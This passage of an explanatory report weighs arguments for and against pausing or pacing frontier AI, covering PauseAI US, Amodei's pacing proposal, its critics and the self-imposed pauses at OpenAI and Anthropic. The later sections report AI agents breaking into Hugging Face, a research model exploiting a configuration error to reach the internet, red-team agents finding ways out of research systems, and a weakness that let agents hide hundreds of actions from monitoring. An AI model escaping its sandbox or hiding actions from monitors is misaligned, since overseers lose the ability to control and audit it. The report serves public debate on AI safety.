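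*Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues that if AI research stopped today, people would still use existing models to spread disinformation and firms would still find new jobs to automate, but society would lack the extra productivity that could pay for a basic income. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a pause to preserve a familiar world, but it also undermines the claim that a pause means stagnation. The post concludes only that both courses carry risks, and leaves open which is worse.

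### A pause that redirects progress

Holly Elmore and Felix De Simone, who lead the campaign group PauseAI US, argue that a pause would not stop progress. In their example, after a door panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in mid-flight, nobody would have called it progress to deliver the next aircraft sooner, because people want aircraft above all to be safe. A pause would mean no new frontier models, but they expect people to use the time for research and for deciding what AI is for. They accuse their opponents of treating all technologies alike and of assuming, because past successes turned out well, that the next technology will too.

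Slowing AI would not cause stagnation in the strict sense, because other fields would still advance, although more slowly than with better AI. It is less certain that research within AI would go ahead. Much of the money and computing power for safety work comes from companies that sell frontier models, and Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system.

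Elmore and De Simone's conditions for ending a pause are harder to reconcile with a temporary pause. In their view, solving the technical problem of making AI share human aims would be necessary but not enough. They suggest seven other conditions that might have to be met first, including trustworthy institutions, plans for global job loss, broad consent (such as a world referendum) and a cultural shift towards thinking about future generations. If each of the seven had a separate 10 per cent chance of being met in any year, one condition would take ten years on average and all seven would take about 25, by this report's calculation. That is most of the remaining life expectancy of a woman of 40. Nobody can say exactly when a culture has shifted, which also makes these conditions more like California's than Asilomar's. Elmore and De Simone might not mind, since they want the choice weighed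 against an indefinite pause.

### The argument over pacing

In 2026, some people building frontier AI began to ask for a slower pace. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asks for an extra year or two for those institutions to catch up. His three steps are outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries.

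Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", but the commitments were narrower than the agreement. Anthropic promised to take the first step, admitting evaluators, on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it, but a company can do that without slowing down. A letter from employees of AI companies had asked for even less. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the letter as a call to prepare to slow down in case that becomes necessary. Preparing requires little and leaves companies free either to slow down or to continue, so someone unsure of the risk can defend it more easily than the other proposals.

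By the earlier break-even figure for lives lost, a two-year delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1.6 percentage points. Gan's plan would lower the risk by far more with a 12-month delay, but only if the forecasters' guesses about safety research are right.

President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, both rejected the proposal. Trump said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Other critics say that pacing serves the companies already in front. They have a point if the rules impose large fixed costs that a small firm can hardly afford, such as rebuilding research systems to higher security standards. But a limit on only the most capable models would hold back the leaders while their followers caught up. The critics have interests too, since Nvidia earns more when developers buy more chips. None of these motives is evidence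 about whether slower development would be safer.

The writer Venkatesh Rao claims that pacing AI development helps to accelerate it. It could, for example, if going at full speed carried a 10 per cent chance each year of an accident that led governments to ban frontier AI for ten years. Each year at full speed would then lose an average of one year of progress, which is as much as it could gain. If this is right, people who fear stagnation have their own reason to slow down, and people who want much less AI should be suspicious of pacing.

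### Pauses at single companies

The only pauses in frontier AI so far have been short ones that companies imposed on themselves. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then let tasks resume one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August smaller training runs were continuing, but the largest planned run and much of the work on Astra, its next model, were still on hold. The largest run restarted ten days later. OpenAI also added permanent monitoring, which it estimated used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work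 being monitored.

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

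OpenAI's second pause redirected effort in the way Elmore and De Simone describe. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's research systems and found several previously unknown ways out, which engineers then closed. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks after training restarted, METR and the research group Redwood reported weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but neither group had verified the patches.

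None of these pauses became a ban, but that is weak evidence that a lasting international halt would end on time. Each company could restart without anyone else's agreement, and it was losing money and ground to its rivals every day it waited. Under an international halt, rivals would stop too, so much of the pressure to restart would disappear. Inspectors and officials would have jobs that depended on the halt, and governments would have to agree that the danger had passed. The company pauses better illustrate the opposite failure, in which work resumes before anyone outside the company has checked the repairs.

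How a halt ends depends partly on what happens if governments do nothing. If a treaty lapsed unless governments renewed it each year, and they had a 90 per cent chance of doing so each time, it would have about a 1-in-200 chance of lasting 50 years. If it instead stayed in force until they repealed it, with a 5 per cent chance of repeal each year, it would have about a 1-in-13 chance. But the treaty that needed renewal would also have only a 35 per cent chance of lasting the ten years that safety researchers might need (calculated here).
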